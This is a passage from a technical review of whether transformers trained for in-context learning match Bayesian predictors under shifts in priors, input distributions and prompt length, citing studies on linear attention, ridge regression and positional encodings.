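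However, the limit of 2.237 bits depends only on the assumption of independent coordinates. A method that counted transitions in each coordinate without using a prior would approach the same value. The prior matters most on short sequences, where the transformers matched the Bayesian less closely. After 32 relabelled tokens at depth 4, the two-layer transformer's regret was 0.209 bits higher than the Bayesian's. With four layers, the difference fell to 0.062 bits in both runs. The larger models are therefore better evidence that transformers approximate the Bayesian's use of its prior.

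Feder and Urbanke also ran two tests within the training family that require more than counting what followed the current token. The source had 64 rows, all variations on one hidden preference for certain tokens. When a token first appears, the sequence has not yet shown what follows it, but the other rows reveal the shared preference. In one such test, after 64 tokens, the Bayesian predictor did 0.799 bits better than a uniform guess, and an eight-layer transformer did 0.793 bits better. When the rows shared no unknown preference, the Bayesian predictor gave uniform predictions, and a transformer trained on that source did almost the same.

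The other test measured the benefit of copying, or raising the probability of the token that followed the current one earlier in the sequence. To isolate this benefit, Feder and Urbanke trained a matching transformer on shuffled sequences, from which it could learn token frequencies but not which tokens follow which. At depth 3, after 64 tokens, knowing the order improved prediction by 0.262 bits for the Bayesian predictor and 0.263 bits for the transformer. At depth 0, where order carries no information, trying to use it made both predictors slightly worse.

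### When no training task fits

The relabelling test is a case of misspecification, because the prior gives the true source zero probability. The posterior then concentrates on the component closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Ferenc Huszár's note *A Research Question* points out that this component may predict worse than a fixed average of several components.

If a Bayesian predictor assumes that a coin has a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, but the true bias is 0.4, its posterior settles on 0.2 because that coin has the smaller divergence from the true one (0.151 bits, compared with 0.551 for the 0.8 coin). The predictor then loses an average of 0.151 bits per toss relative to predicting with the true bias. A fixed average with weight 2/3 on the 0.2 coin and 1/3 on the 0.8 coin would predict exactly 0.4 and avoid this loss. Bayes' rule does not find these weights because it computes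 the probability that each coin produced all the tosses.

In Huszár's example, a symbol has probability 1/3 or 2/3 in the training sequences and 1/2 in the test sequences. Training hardly constrains a transformer's forecasts on such test sequences, so Huszár leaves open whether the model would continue to follow Bayes' rule, do better or produce nonsense.

Feder and Urbanke ran nearly the same experiment. They tested the transformer trained on biases of 0.2 and 0.8 on a coin with a bias of 0.4. After 256 tosses, its regret was 0.130 bits, slightly below the exact Bayesian's 0.151. A constant forecast of about 0.21 would have the same regret, so the transformer was still much closer to the training bias of 0.2 than to the true bias of 0.4. A transformer trained on a uniform prior had a regret of 0.003 bits, the same as its Bayesian counterpart.

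Larger differences appeared when the bias changed from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 tosses. At one point, the regret of the transformer trained on the two biases was 0.17 bits below the Bayesian's. On sequences from its training prior, its forecasts diverged from the Bayesian's by only about 0.00001 bits on average. For the transformer trained on the uniform prior, the difference in regret stayed below 0.009 bits in all the coin tests. This smaller difference is expected from the probability-ratio argument, because such prompts are far less unusual under a uniform prior.

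Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour*, report a departure in the same direction. In their small-scale experiments, transformers were less likely than exact inference to settle on a single training component. The researchers compare this to tempered Bayesian inference, which raises the likelihood to a power below one so that evidence counts for less.

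In the example above, suppose the 0.4 coin has landed heads in 40 of 100 tosses. The exact posterior odds in favour of the 0.8 coin are 1 to 4²⁰, so the forecast is 0.20. Raising the likelihood to the power 1/20 changes the odds to 1 to 4 and the forecast to 0.32, which reduces the regret from 0.151 to 0.020 bits. But tempering with a fixed power only delays the collapse. After 400 heads in 1,000 tosses, the tempered forecast is again 0.20.

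### The limits of the agreement

Feder and Urbanke state that agreement in loss does not establish that a transformer computes a posterior. They hypothesize that it may instead reproduce the Bayesian's forecasts by using attention to select the relevant earlier positions and accumulate counts from them, and other layers to turn the counts into probabilities. They propose comparing a network's attention patterns and internal activity with the counts that the Bayesian needs.

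They also note their evidence comes from artificial sources with at most 64 symbols and from models with at most 26 million parameters. Some models, including the two-layer transformer in the table, had only one training run. In the hardest comparisons, the larger models also had more training and a different learning-rate schedule, so the results don't isolate the effect of size.

Feder and Urbanke expect language models to behave similarly, with assumptions learned in training continuing to make predictions worse however long an unfamiliar prompt becomes, but they have not tested this. They also expect the correspondence to fail when the training data are not new draws from a stable family, because there would then be no Bayesian predictor to match. This is too strong for a fixed pool of tasks, since a Bayesian predictor with the pool as its prior still exists. Raventós and colleagues found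 that transformers trained on small pools match that predictor.

### A classifier that fails when the offset grows

The evidence against the Bayesian reading is clearer in Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026), in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*. Each of their tasks consists of two clouds of points in 16 dimensions, with centres at k + μ and k − μ. The vector μ has length one and a random direction, and k is a random offset that moves both clouds together. The transformer receives 32 points labelled by cloud and has to classify another point x. The best decision depends on

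μ·(x − k),

which is positive on one side of the midpoint and negative on the other. This quantity is half the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable x is under one cloud than under the other. The offset is a nuisance variable, which reveals nothing about the label but must be subtracted before classifying.

Chaudhry and Gadkari generated new tasks throughout training instead of using a fixed pool. Each coordinate of the offset k had a standard deviation of 3. On tasks of the same kind, the transformer's accuracy was 78.3%, and its output had a correlation of 0.86 with the true log-likelihood ratio. When they raised the offset's standard deviation to 9, accuracy fell to 64.7% (±4.8 percentage points across three training runs) and the correlation fell to 0.57. They conclude that the transformer had learned a local approximation suited to the training range.

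Their benchmark was an oracle that is given μ and k and reaches 84.6%. A Bayesian has to estimate both from the prompt, so the gap between the transformer and the oracle overstates how far the transformer was from optimal in distribution. Chaudhry and Gadkari don't report the Bayesian's accuracy, but one can estimate it from their set-up. With about 16 points from each cloud, half the difference between the clouds' averages estimates μ with an error variance of 1/32 in each dimension. These errors tilt the decision boundary and lower the achievable accuracy to about 79%. The transformer was therefore already close to the Bayesian in distribution.

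The shift barely affects a Bayesian with the old prior. Its prior for the offset is too narrow for the new tasks, but 32 examples outweigh it, so it pulls the estimate of each coordinate of k towards zero by only about a third of one percent. For a typical offset in the test, this moves the boundary by about 0.03, while each cloud's centre is 1 from the midpoint. The Bayesian would still classify about 79% of points correctly, so an outdated prior does not explain the transformer's fall to 64.7%.

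Accuracy on the large offsets began to rise late in training but levelled off well below accuracy on ordinary tasks. Training for longer might therefore not have narrowed the gap any further.

In a second kind of task, the clouds had the same centre but different spreads. The transformer scored 83.0%, close to the oracle's 84.0%. Chaudhry and Gadkari did not shift the distribution of these tasks.

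### Prompts that no training task could produce

Some prompts have probability zero under every training task. Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero, so the posterior is undefined. A transformer still makes a forecast, and Ujváry and colleagues report that it can be sensible.

The clearest example comes from an earlier paper by the same group, *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024), in which Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues trained networks on strings such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. These strings obey two rules, that the numbers of a's and b's are equal and that all the a's come before the b's. A prompt such as bbaab breaks the order rule, but a network can still obey the other rule by adding one a and stopping. Mészáros and colleagues call this rule extrapolation.

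The transformer kept the numbers equal in 66% of its completions, compared with 38% for an LSTM, 30% for Mamba, another alternative to the transformer, and 15% for choosing symbols at random. The networks' accuracies are the highest each reached, averaged over five runs. The transformer had a slightly higher test loss than the other two networks, so loss on ordinary strings did not predict which network would extrapolate best.

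The transformer followed the unbroken rule 98% of the time on strings of nested brackets. On two simpler languages that require an even number of a's, it did no better than chance. But it also failed on ordinary strings from those languages, so its failures there are little evidence about extrapolation.

Ujváry and colleagues conclude that such behaviour goes beyond any generalised Bayesian inference that uses only the training data. Averaging over the training components certainly cannot produce it. The workshop paper *Transcending Bayesian Inference* also reports compositional generalisation where the posterior is undefined, and suggests that transformers learn general algorithms in addition to fitting the training mixture.

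However, a Bayesian with a slightly wider prior could produce the same behaviour. Suppose the prior gives a probability of one in a billion to the language of strings with equally many a's and b's in any order, and the rest to the training language. After bbaab, only the wider language remains possible, so it gets all the posterior probability, and the Bayesian completes the string with equal numbers of a's and b's. Including the wider language in the prior raises the loss on a training string by less than two billionths of a bit, so training would do little to remove it.

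Mészáros and colleagues propose a more general account of this kind. It assigns prior weights to all computable rules for continuing a prompt, favouring those with short programs, and updates the weights on the training data. Many rules fit the training data equally well but continue bbaab differently, and the simpler ones have more influence. The account treats training as a form of inference and does not update the weights further on the test prompt. Its predictions cannot be computed exactly, and the 66% figure alone does not show that transformers approximate them.

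### What could explain the disagreement

The table compares the transformers with a Bayesian that keeps its training prior. The figure of about 79% is the estimate derived above.

| Test | Measure | Bayesian | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled tokens, depth 4 | Regret | 2.299 bits | 2.309 bits |
| Two new matrices, depth 4 | Regret | 0.417 bits | 0.416 bits |
| Coin with a bias of 0.4 | Regret | 0.151 bits | 0.130 bits |
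| Larger offsets | Accuracy | about 79% | 64.7% |
| Broken order rule | Numbers kept equal | undefined | 66% |

Feder and Urbanke's transformer and Chaudhry and Gadkari's both have two layers, with the same width and number of attention heads, so network size does not explain why a transformer matched the Bayesian on relabelled tokens but not on larger offsets.

A fixed pool of tasks does not explain this either, since both studies drew new tasks throughout training. A pool may still help explain why Liu and colleagues found a mismatch when they raised the noise level. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on finite pools of biased dice, regressions and Markov chains. On pool tasks, the models behaved like a Bayesian choosing among those tasks. On new tasks, they could rely on statistics of the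 prompt, such as how often each face of a die had come up, but only if the pool was large enough. A close match to Bayesian predictions on pool tasks may therefore reveal little about how such a model treats other tasks. The prior on biases of 0.2 and 0.8 is in effect a pool of two tasks, which is consistent with the transformer's forecasts staying near 0.2 for the 0.4 coin.

The size of the shift matters, but probability ratios measure it poorly here. A relabelled sequence of 1,024 tokens is more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as probable in the test as in training. That ratio is far too large for any guarantee based on such ratios to cover, yet the transformer's predictions closely matched those of the Bayesian predictor.

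A more promising explanation is that the results depend on whether the quantities the network works with stay within their training range. Relabelling introduces no new tokens. Under the old code, the network can still count how often each of eight values follows another, although the counts are more even than most in training. The larger offsets, however, take the inputs outside their usual range. A typical offset has a length of about 12 in training and 36 in the test, while the centres of the two clouds are always 2 apart. The network also rescales its internal vectors to a standard size, so a larger offset may leave less room to represent the difference between the clouds. Discrete tokens avoid this problem because the set of possible inputs is fixed.

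Smaller shifts in continuous data do less harm. *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* doubled and quadrupled the variance of regression coefficients, among other changes, and performance almost always fell only modestly. Quadrupling the variance doubles the standard deviation, whereas Chaudhry and Gadkari tripled the standard deviation in 16 dimensions at once, which made nearly every test offset larger than almost all training offsets.

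These studies differ in too many ways to settle the matter. A more direct test would vary the standard deviation of the offset from 3 to 9 in small steps. The old-prior Bayesian's accuracy should stay near 79% throughout. If the range of the inputs is the cause, the transformer's accuracy should begin to fall as the offsets exceed those in training, and training it on larger offsets should raise the standard deviation at which this happens.

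## Tests that change the distribution of the inputs

Chaudhry and Gadkari's larger offsets changed the tasks as well as the inputs, because the offset is one of the hidden quantities a Bayesian must infer. In linear regression, researchers can change the inputs alone. Ridge regression, the Bayesian predictor for these tasks, remains optimal when they do, so an outdated prior cannot explain why a model's predictions differ from ridge regression's.

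Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, derive the ridge formula without assuming that the inputs in a prompt are independent. They also explain that adding noise to the outputs is a different kind of test because it changes the best prediction for the same prompt, from least squares to ridge regression.

Guarantees based on probability ratios help little here. If the inputs are Gaussian and their variance at least doubles, the chi-squared divergence between test and training prompts is infinite, so Ma and colleagues' bound is vacuous. How a network treats such inputs depends on the rule it happened to learn.

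### A layer that stores the training covariance

For one small transformer, the learned rule is known exactly. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) studies a single layer of linear attention, which weights earlier positions by their raw similarity scores. Ordinary attention first applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The training tasks have no noise, and the task weights come from a standard normal distribution. The inputs have mean zero and a covariance matrix Λ, which records the variance of each input and how the inputs vary together.

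Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved that gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, reaches the lowest loss this layer can have, given a suitable starting point. For a new input x, the trained layer predicts

ŷ = xᵀ Γ⁻¹ [(1/M) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ], where Γ = (1 + 1/N) Λ + (1/N) tr(Λ) I.

Here M is the number of examples in the test prompt, N is the number in each training prompt, and tr(Λ) is the sum of the input variances. Least squares, which is the limit of ridge regression without noise, predicts

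ŷ = xᵀ [(1/M) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ]⁻¹ [(1/M) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ].

The two formulas differ only in the matrix they invert. Least squares calculates its matrix from the inputs in the prompt, while the layer uses a fixed matrix Γ, stored in its weights, that depends on the training covariance and the training prompt length N. The 1/N terms in Γ shrink the prediction to allow for sampling error. For 20-dimensional inputs with identity covariance, Γ is (1 + 21/N) I, which is about 1.5 I for training prompts of 40 examples and 1.02 I for prompts of 1,000.

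If the layer was trained on long prompts with identity covariance, Γ is close to I. On a long prompt of the same kind, the average of yᵢxᵢ is close to the true weights, so the prediction is nearly right. Doubling every input multiplies the covariance by four. Each output doubles too, so each product yᵢxᵢ is four times as large, and the stored matrix does not correct for this. If the right answer for the new input is 3, the layer predicts about 12. In ridge regression, XᵀX also grows by a factor of four and cancels the increase. The ridge prediction even improves slightly, because the penalty matters less relative to the data.

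Zhang, Frei and Bartlett conclude that the layer does not implement least squares, even though the predictions look similar in some settings. The layer is also a clear example of a small Bayes gap that does not carry over to a new input distribution, although the gap is small only for long prompts. In 20 dimensions, if test prompts are as long as training prompts, their formula implies that the layer's squared error in distribution is 21/(N + 21) of the error from always predicting zero, where N is the number of examples in the prompt. That is 34% for 40 examples and 1% for 2,000. The Bayesian's error is zero in both cases, since 20 noise-free examples determine the weights.

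### Shifts in the tasks and in the query

The same formula shows which other shifts the layer tolerates. It does not depend on the distribution of the true weights, so on long prompts the layer predicts well for weights of any size or direction. Noise in the outputs averages out. When the outputs are a non-linear function of the inputs, the prediction approaches that of the best linear rule if both the training and test prompts are long.

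A query shift changes the distribution of the final input, whose output the model has to predict, but not that of the examples. The layer also remains accurate under this shift on long prompts, because the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ still matches the stored covariance. On short prompts, its accuracy depends on how the query relates to the examples. For instance, after training with identity covariance, the layer predicts exactly zero for a query orthogonal to all the examples. Ridge regression with the same prior also predicts zero, since the examples contain no information about that direction.

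Passing these tests is therefore weak evidence of Bayesian inference, because a rule that differs from ridge regression by a factor of four under one shift can closely match it under two others.

### More layers, same stored covariance

A deeper network may not correct the error. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, analysed linear attention with several layers that share the same weights. Each layer performs one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt, adjusting an estimate of the regression weights to reduce the remaining error. If all training prompts are very long and have the same covariance, the network fits its steps to that covariance. A single layer can then reach zero loss, and more layers bring no benefit.

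The steps may be the wrong size at test time. If training used identity covariance and the test inputs have variance a, each layer multiplies the remaining error in the weights by 1 − a. The table, calculated from Bordelon and colleagues' formula, gives the squared error on long, noise-free prompts as a multiple of the error from always predicting zero.

| Input variance in the test | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
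|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 9 | 81 | 6,561 |

Extra layers help with moderate shifts because later steps correct the errors left by earlier ones. Above a variance of 2, each step overshoots by more than the error it is correcting, so extra layers make the prediction worse. Ridge regression would have zero error in every row.

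Bordelon and colleagues also rotated the input covariance, which moves the variance to other directions without changing its total. The loss rose with the angle of rotation at every depth, so it depends on more than the size of the inputs.

### Early tests on full transformers

Researchers had tested ordinary transformers on shifted inputs before this theory existed. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a 12-layer transformer on noise-free regressions with 20 inputs. After 20 examples, when least squares has zero error, the transformer's error was 0.02 on a scale where each input dimension contributes equally. After 40 examples, it was 0.0006. Recalling the closest of the 32 million weight vectors from training would have left an error of about 0.2, so the network must have learned a more general method.

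Garg and colleagues then changed the prompts. In one test, the examples all lay in one orthant, a region where each coordinate has a fixed sign, and the query lay in another. In a different test, they scaled only the query, and the error grew little when the query was between a sixteenth and twice its usual size. They concluded that performance was quite robust. However, in all but one kind of shifted prompt, they rescaled the inputs so that their average squared length matched training. The exception was the test that scaled the whole prompt. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett point out that the full transformers failed that test in the same way as the linear layer.

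Garg and colleagues also found that larger models often performed much better under shifts, even when their error on ordinary prompts was only slightly lower. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz compared transformers with networks that average a learned summary of each example, and found that the architectures' ranking on ordinary prompts did not predict their ranking on shifted ones.

Ahuja and Lopez-Paz shifted the mean of each of the ten input coordinates from 0 to 2 or to 4. At a mean of 2, the transformers degraded gracefully while the other networks became erratic. At a mean of 4, neither kind could learn from the prompt. Even the shift to 2, which Ahuja and Lopez-Paz call mild, is large. It gives a typical input vector a length of about 7.1, and only about one training input in four million is that long. Degrading gracefully so far outside the training data is an achievement, but the Bayesian predictor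 would not have degraded at all on noise-free prompts of ten or more examples.

### Training on many covariances

Varying the covariance during training did not correct the predictions of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett's single layer, even though it is an obvious remedy for a network that fails because it stores one covariance. For each training prompt, they drew the variance of every input from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The layer can still store only one matrix, and with long prompts it learns to multiply the average of yᵢxᵢ by 1/3. An input with variance λ then contributes λ/3 times the right value to the prediction, so on average the layer predicts one third of the right answer.

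The layer fails because it cannot represent the right rule. Covariate shift is not the cause, since the test covariances come from the same distribution as the training ones. The layer's squared error is a third of the error from always predicting zero, however long the prompts are, while the Bayesian's is zero. With two layers of the kind that Bordelon and colleagues study, and the best step size, the ratio falls to about 0.21. This agrees with their general result that depth helps when the covariance changes from prompt to prompt, even if prompts are infinitely long. With randomly rotated covariances, no single stored matrix fits every prompt, and training pushes the network towards a generic procedure that works from the inputs in the prompt.

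Zhang, Frei and Bartlett ran the same comparison on transformers with the GPT-2 architecture, again with 20 inputs. Some had trained only on identity covariance and others on the exponential variances. The tests used exponential variances multiplied by 1, 4 or 9.

- **Multiplied by 1.** The transformers trained on identity covariance succeeded. A linear layer with the same training would have had three times the error of always predicting zero.
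- **Multiplied by 4.** The transformers trained on identity covariance failed, and varied training improved the predictions.
- **Multiplied by 9.** Varied training still helped, but the transformers did not match least squares.

The larger networks had therefore learned a better rule than the linear layer's, but one with a limited range. (Their errors also jumped on prompts longer than those in training, which is a separate problem.)

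Liu and colleagues applied the remedy to their transformers that predict both an output and its uncertainty. For each training sequence, they drew eight new variances uniformly between 0 and 2 and generated independent inputs with those variances. They then tested the models on four covariances that differ markedly from those used in training.

| Inputs | Variances in the eight directions | Total variance |
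|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 each | 8 |
| Varied training | 0 to 2, new for each sequence | 8 on average, at most 16 |
| Large covariance test | 4 each | 32 |
| Decreasing test | 8, 4, 2.7, … down to 1 | 21.7 |
| Shrinking test | 8, 2, 0.9, … down to 0.125 | 12.2 |
| Rotated test | as in the decreasing test, but in random directions | 21.7 |

Each test includes at least one direction with a larger variance than any in varied training. The rotated test also makes the inputs correlated, which they never were in training. Liu and colleagues measured each model's distance from the Bayesian predictor's output and from its uncertainty. On all four tests and both measures, the models with varied training came closer to the Bayesian predictor than those with ordinary training, but this doesn't show that they matched it.

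Liu and colleagues describe the stored covariance as a statistical shortcut that helps on inputs from the training distribution but hurts on others. On this view, varied training works because it stops the shortcut from helping during training.

### A bound on the penalty

Wakayama and Suzuki limit how much a change in the inputs can increase the Bayes gap. They measure the change by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For example, turning a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 into one with standard deviation 2 requires an average move of 0.80. Their theorem applies this idea to whole prompts:

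|Bayes gap on test prompts − Bayes gap on training prompts| ≤ C × Wasserstein distance,

where the distance is an average over prompt lengths. The constant C is larger if the Bayesian's predictions or the network's change sharply when the prompt changes slightly.

Unlike probability ratios, this bound can be useful for inputs that had zero probability in training, because it stays finite as long as they are close to inputs that did occur. But it requires bounded inputs and outputs, and the penalty is small only if both the constant and the shift are small. Wakayama and Suzuki suggest that limiting the size of the weight matrices and outputs may keep the constant small.

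They also write that the gap increases in proportion to the shift, but the theorem proves only an upper bound, so the gap could grow more slowly or even shrink. The error of the single linear layer, which the theorem doesn't cover because the layer's outputs are unbounded, grows unevenly. As a share of the error from always predicting zero, it is 1% when the input variance rises from 1 to 1.1 and 900% when the variance rises to 4.

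The shift can also change the posterior variance, but that affects an exact Bayesian just as much.

### Correcting the scale from outside

A fixed network can also recover if someone adjusts its attention temperature. The network divides its attention scores by this number before turning them into weights, so a higher temperature makes the weights more even. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* derives the best temperature for a single layer with an approximate form of softmax attention. If the layer was trained at a temperature of 1 on inputs with identity covariance, and the test inputs have variance a, the best temperature approaches a as the prompt grows.

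In the worked example, inputs of variance 4 make the prediction four times too large. The part learned from the examples is inversely proportional to the temperature in this simplified layer, so a temperature of 4 corrects the prediction. In simulations with 50 inputs, the adjusted layer again came close to the Bayesian predictor after a covariance shift.

On long prompts with Liu and colleagues' decreasing covariance, a layer fitted to identity covariance would have about 20 times the error of always predicting zero. The best temperature, about 6.3, would reduce that ratio to 0.28. The remaining error arises because the variance differs between directions, and no single temperature fits them all.

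A shift in the mean harms this layer less. In the derivation, approximate softmax attention is insensitive to such shifts, unlike linear attention, because it in effect subtracts the average input. Full transformers can still fail under these shifts, as those of Ahuja and Lopez-Paz did when the mean moved to 4.

The temperature results help to locate the fault in the simplified layer. Most of its rule still works after a uniform change of scale, but one stored quantity is wrong. The results are not evidence that the layer infers the scale, because the correction is calculated outside the network, and an exact Bayesian would need no correction.

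### Inference or a wider training distribution

Ridge regression is optimal under both ordinary and varied training, so the two kinds of training differ only in which prompts the training loss constrains. When varied training improves a network, it teaches the network something that ordinary training did not determine, so the improvement does not show that the original network was already performing Bayesian inference.

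For test covariances within the new training range, success is just good performance in distribution. Liu and colleagues' tests go further. A typical prompt of 100 examples with a variance of 4 in all eight directions is about 2⁹³⁰ times as probable in the test as in ordinary training, and about 2²²⁰ times as probable as in varied training. Varied training makes such prompts far less unusual, but in practice they would still never occur during it, so the smaller errors on them require some extrapolation. I think this favours the view that varied training teaches a more general rule, at least in part.

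However, the rule need not involve a prior, because on long prompts least squares and ridge regression give almost the same outputs and both adapt to new inputs. The prior has a clearer effect on short prompts, where it pulls the estimate further towards zero. With one input variable, four examples and a noise variance equal to the prior variance, ridge regression multiplies the least-squares estimate by 0.80 if the squared inputs average 1. The factor should fall to 0.50 if they average 0.25, and rise to 0.94 if they average 4. A network that had only learned to shrink its estimates by a fifth would keep the factor at 0.80.

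A general rule also need not work at every scale. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) predicts that, on long prompts, the output of an ordinary attention layer follows the covariance of the prompt's inputs. Least squares needs the inverse of that covariance, which a network can approximate by repeated steps of gradient descent. These steps converge only if the step size is below 2 divided by the largest variance. Smaller steps converge on larger inputs but need many layers. With a step size of 0.01, removing 99% of the squared error in a direction with variance 0.25 takes about 920 steps. A network with a dozen layers has to take larger steps, and training would favour step sizes that suit the variances in the training data. Such a network would use the prompt's own covariance but still fail when the inputs became large enough, as the GPT-2 models with varied training did when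 the variances were nine times their usual size.

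## Tests that change the length of the prompt

The GPT-2 models that failed on large inputs also made much larger errors once a prompt held more examples than those in training. Bayes' rule still applies to such prompts, and only the balance between the prior and the data should change. In ridge regression, this becomes visible if one divides everything by the number of examples, M:

ŵ = [(1/M) XᵀX + (σ²/(τ²M)) I]⁻¹ [(1/M) Xᵀy].

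As the number of examples M grows, the averages (1/M)XᵀX and (1/M)Xᵀy converge, while the penalty σ²/(τ²M) keeps shrinking. If the noise variance equals the prior variance, the penalty is 0.1 after 10 examples and 0.01 after 100. A model that computed posteriors would adjust the penalty correctly at any prompt length. A model trained only on prompts of 40 examples could instead have learned a fixed penalty of 0.025, with no effect on its training loss.

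The model usually learns to predict each output in a sequence from the examples before it, so training covers short prompts. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) accordingly bounds the error of a trained model on prompts with no more examples than the training prompts. The bound does not cover longer prompts, which never occur in training.

### Training on at most 44 or at least 45 examples

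Liu and colleagues trained transformers to predict an output and its uncertainty, using prompts of 1 to 44 examples for some models and 45 to 100 for others. They then tested every model on prompts of 1 to 100 examples, which included prompts longer than the first group's training prompts and shorter than the second group's. They measured how far each model's predicted uncertainty was from the Bayesian predictor's.

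The models also differed in their positional encodings. Some had none, and others had the standard ones, which mark each item's true place in the sequence. In two further versions, the position count for each training sequence started at a random offset, up to 22 in one version and up to 100 in the other. These models therefore trained on high position numbers without training on long prompts. They received the standard encodings in the tests.

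Models trained on prompts of at most 44 examples were also tested on longer prompts. Without positional encodings, their uncertainty stayed close to the Bayesian predictor's, but performance dropped sharply with standard encodings. The random offsets helped significantly at positions whose numbers had occurred in training.

A network might fail on long prompts because it cannot combine more examples than it had in training, or it might combine them well but make errors because the position numbers are unfamiliar. Prompts of more than 44 examples were equally new to all four versions, so an inability to combine more examples should have affected all of them. The large errors appeared mainly when the position numbers were also new, which suggests that the unfamiliar numbers caused them.

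The models trained on at least 45 examples give less support to the Bayesian reading. Removing the encodings helped them on shorter prompts, but their predictions still got worse below about 20 examples, where an exact Bayesian would rely on its prior. Knowing the prior was useful in training, since it still supplies almost half of the Bayesian's estimate of the noise variance after 45 examples. The networks seem to have learned to weigh prior and data at the lengths they trained on, without acquiring a prior that they could use with little data.

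### Error spikes in earlier experiments

Positional encodings may also explain why errors spiked when Zhang, Frei and Bartlett tested their GPT-2 models on prompts longer than those used in training. The models were trained on prompts of 40, 70 or 100 examples, and the spikes appeared whether or not the input covariance varied in training. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position. The vectors start as random numbers, and training updates only those for positions that occur. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett conjecture that examples beyond the training length therefore had random encodings.

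Liu and colleagues add that a popular software package for GPT-2 inserts encodings by default, so some researchers may have used them unintentionally. Their experiment makes this diagnosis plausible, although they did not rerun the earlier models. It also doesn't explain why the spikes were smaller when the inputs had a higher variance. Perhaps the random encodings have less effect when the inputs are larger.

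Learned positional encodings can worsen generalisation even when the prompt length does not change. *Impact of Positional Encoding* (2025) measured the generalisation gap, the difference between test and training loss, for in-context regression with 6 to 30 examples. The gap was larger with learned encodings than with none at every length tested. At 30 examples it was 0.81 with learned encodings, 0.68 with none, and 0.66 with rotary encodings, which represent relative positions by rotating the network's internal vectors.

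*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports a smoother decline in accuracy on longer sequences. A transformer with 2.68 million parameters learned to track the unseen state of a hidden Markov model from sequences of 20 steps. Within that length, the entropy of its predictions (a measure of how uncertain they are) differed from the exact posterior's by an average of 0.000075 bits. The difference stayed small at 30 and 50 steps, rising gradually with no jump at step 20. The paper calls this strong evidence that the network applies the same update at every step.

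However, length probably matters less in this task than in regression. The state keeps changing, so old observations usually lose relevance, and the Bayesian's answer at step 50 depends mostly on recent ones. In regression, example 1 remains as informative as example 50. Also, two distributions can have the same entropy but favour different states.

### A penalty fixed by the training length

Removing positional encodings can't solve every problem with length. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett's single layer of linear attention has none, yet its stored matrix depends on the training prompt length, N. With 8 inputs, identity covariance and no noise, the matrix is

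Γ = (1 + 1/N + 8/N) I,

which is 1.225 I for N = 40. On a very long test prompt, the average of yᵢxᵢ approaches the true weights, and the layer divides it by 1.225. Its predictions therefore approach 0.816 times the right answer and stay about 18% too small however many examples one adds.

Their general error formula confirms this. For a test prompt of M examples, the squared error, as a share of the error from always predicting zero, is

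(9/M)/1.225² + (9/40)²/1.225² ≈ 6.0/M + 0.034.

The constant 0.034 is the square of 0.184, the shortfall just calculated. Ridge regression without noise would have no error after eight examples.

Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, extend the comparison to tasks with noise, where the best possible predictor also makes errors. Noise adds (σ²/(τ²N)) I to the stored matrix. The layer thus contains a penalty suited to N examples, while ridge regression uses one suited to the M examples in the prompt. Let λᵢ be the input variances, and write μ_M for σ²/(τ²M) and μ_N for σ²/(τ²N). Their Theorem 5.3 states that the layer's error beyond the unavoidable noise is, up to constant factors,

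τ² Σ min(μ_M, λᵢ) + τ² (μ_M − μ_N)² Σ min(λᵢ/μ_N², 1/λᵢ) min(λᵢ/μ_M, 1).

The first sum is the error of ridge regression. The rest is the extra error from changing the length, which is zero when M equals N and small when they are close. The layer therefore stays near-optimal at similar lengths, provided the signal is not too strong relative to the noise. After larger changes, it may be far from optimal.

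The table gives an example with eight inputs, each with variance 1/8, where the noise and each weight have variance 1. The layer was trained on prompts of 40 examples. The errors exclude the noise, and always predicting zero would give an error of 1. The layer's errors come from the exact formula, and the errors for ridge regression come from a close approximation.

| Examples in the test prompt | Ridge regression | Linear attention layer |
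|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 4,000 | 0.002 | 0.09 |

Even at 40 examples, the layer's error is about 50% above the Bayesian predictor's, which is still a match under the theorem because the theorem ignores constant factors. With five examples, the layer does worse than always predicting zero, because it gives a noisy average the same weight as it would with 40. Liu and colleagues' transformers are far more complex, but those trained on long prompts also did badly on short ones.

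In the table, the layer's error falls with each increase in prompt length. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) derives that, for linear attention in general, longer test prompts can only lower the error. But the Bayesian's error falls much faster here, and at 400 examples the layer's error is more than five times the Bayesian's. A falling error therefore doesn't show that a model remains close to the Bayesian.

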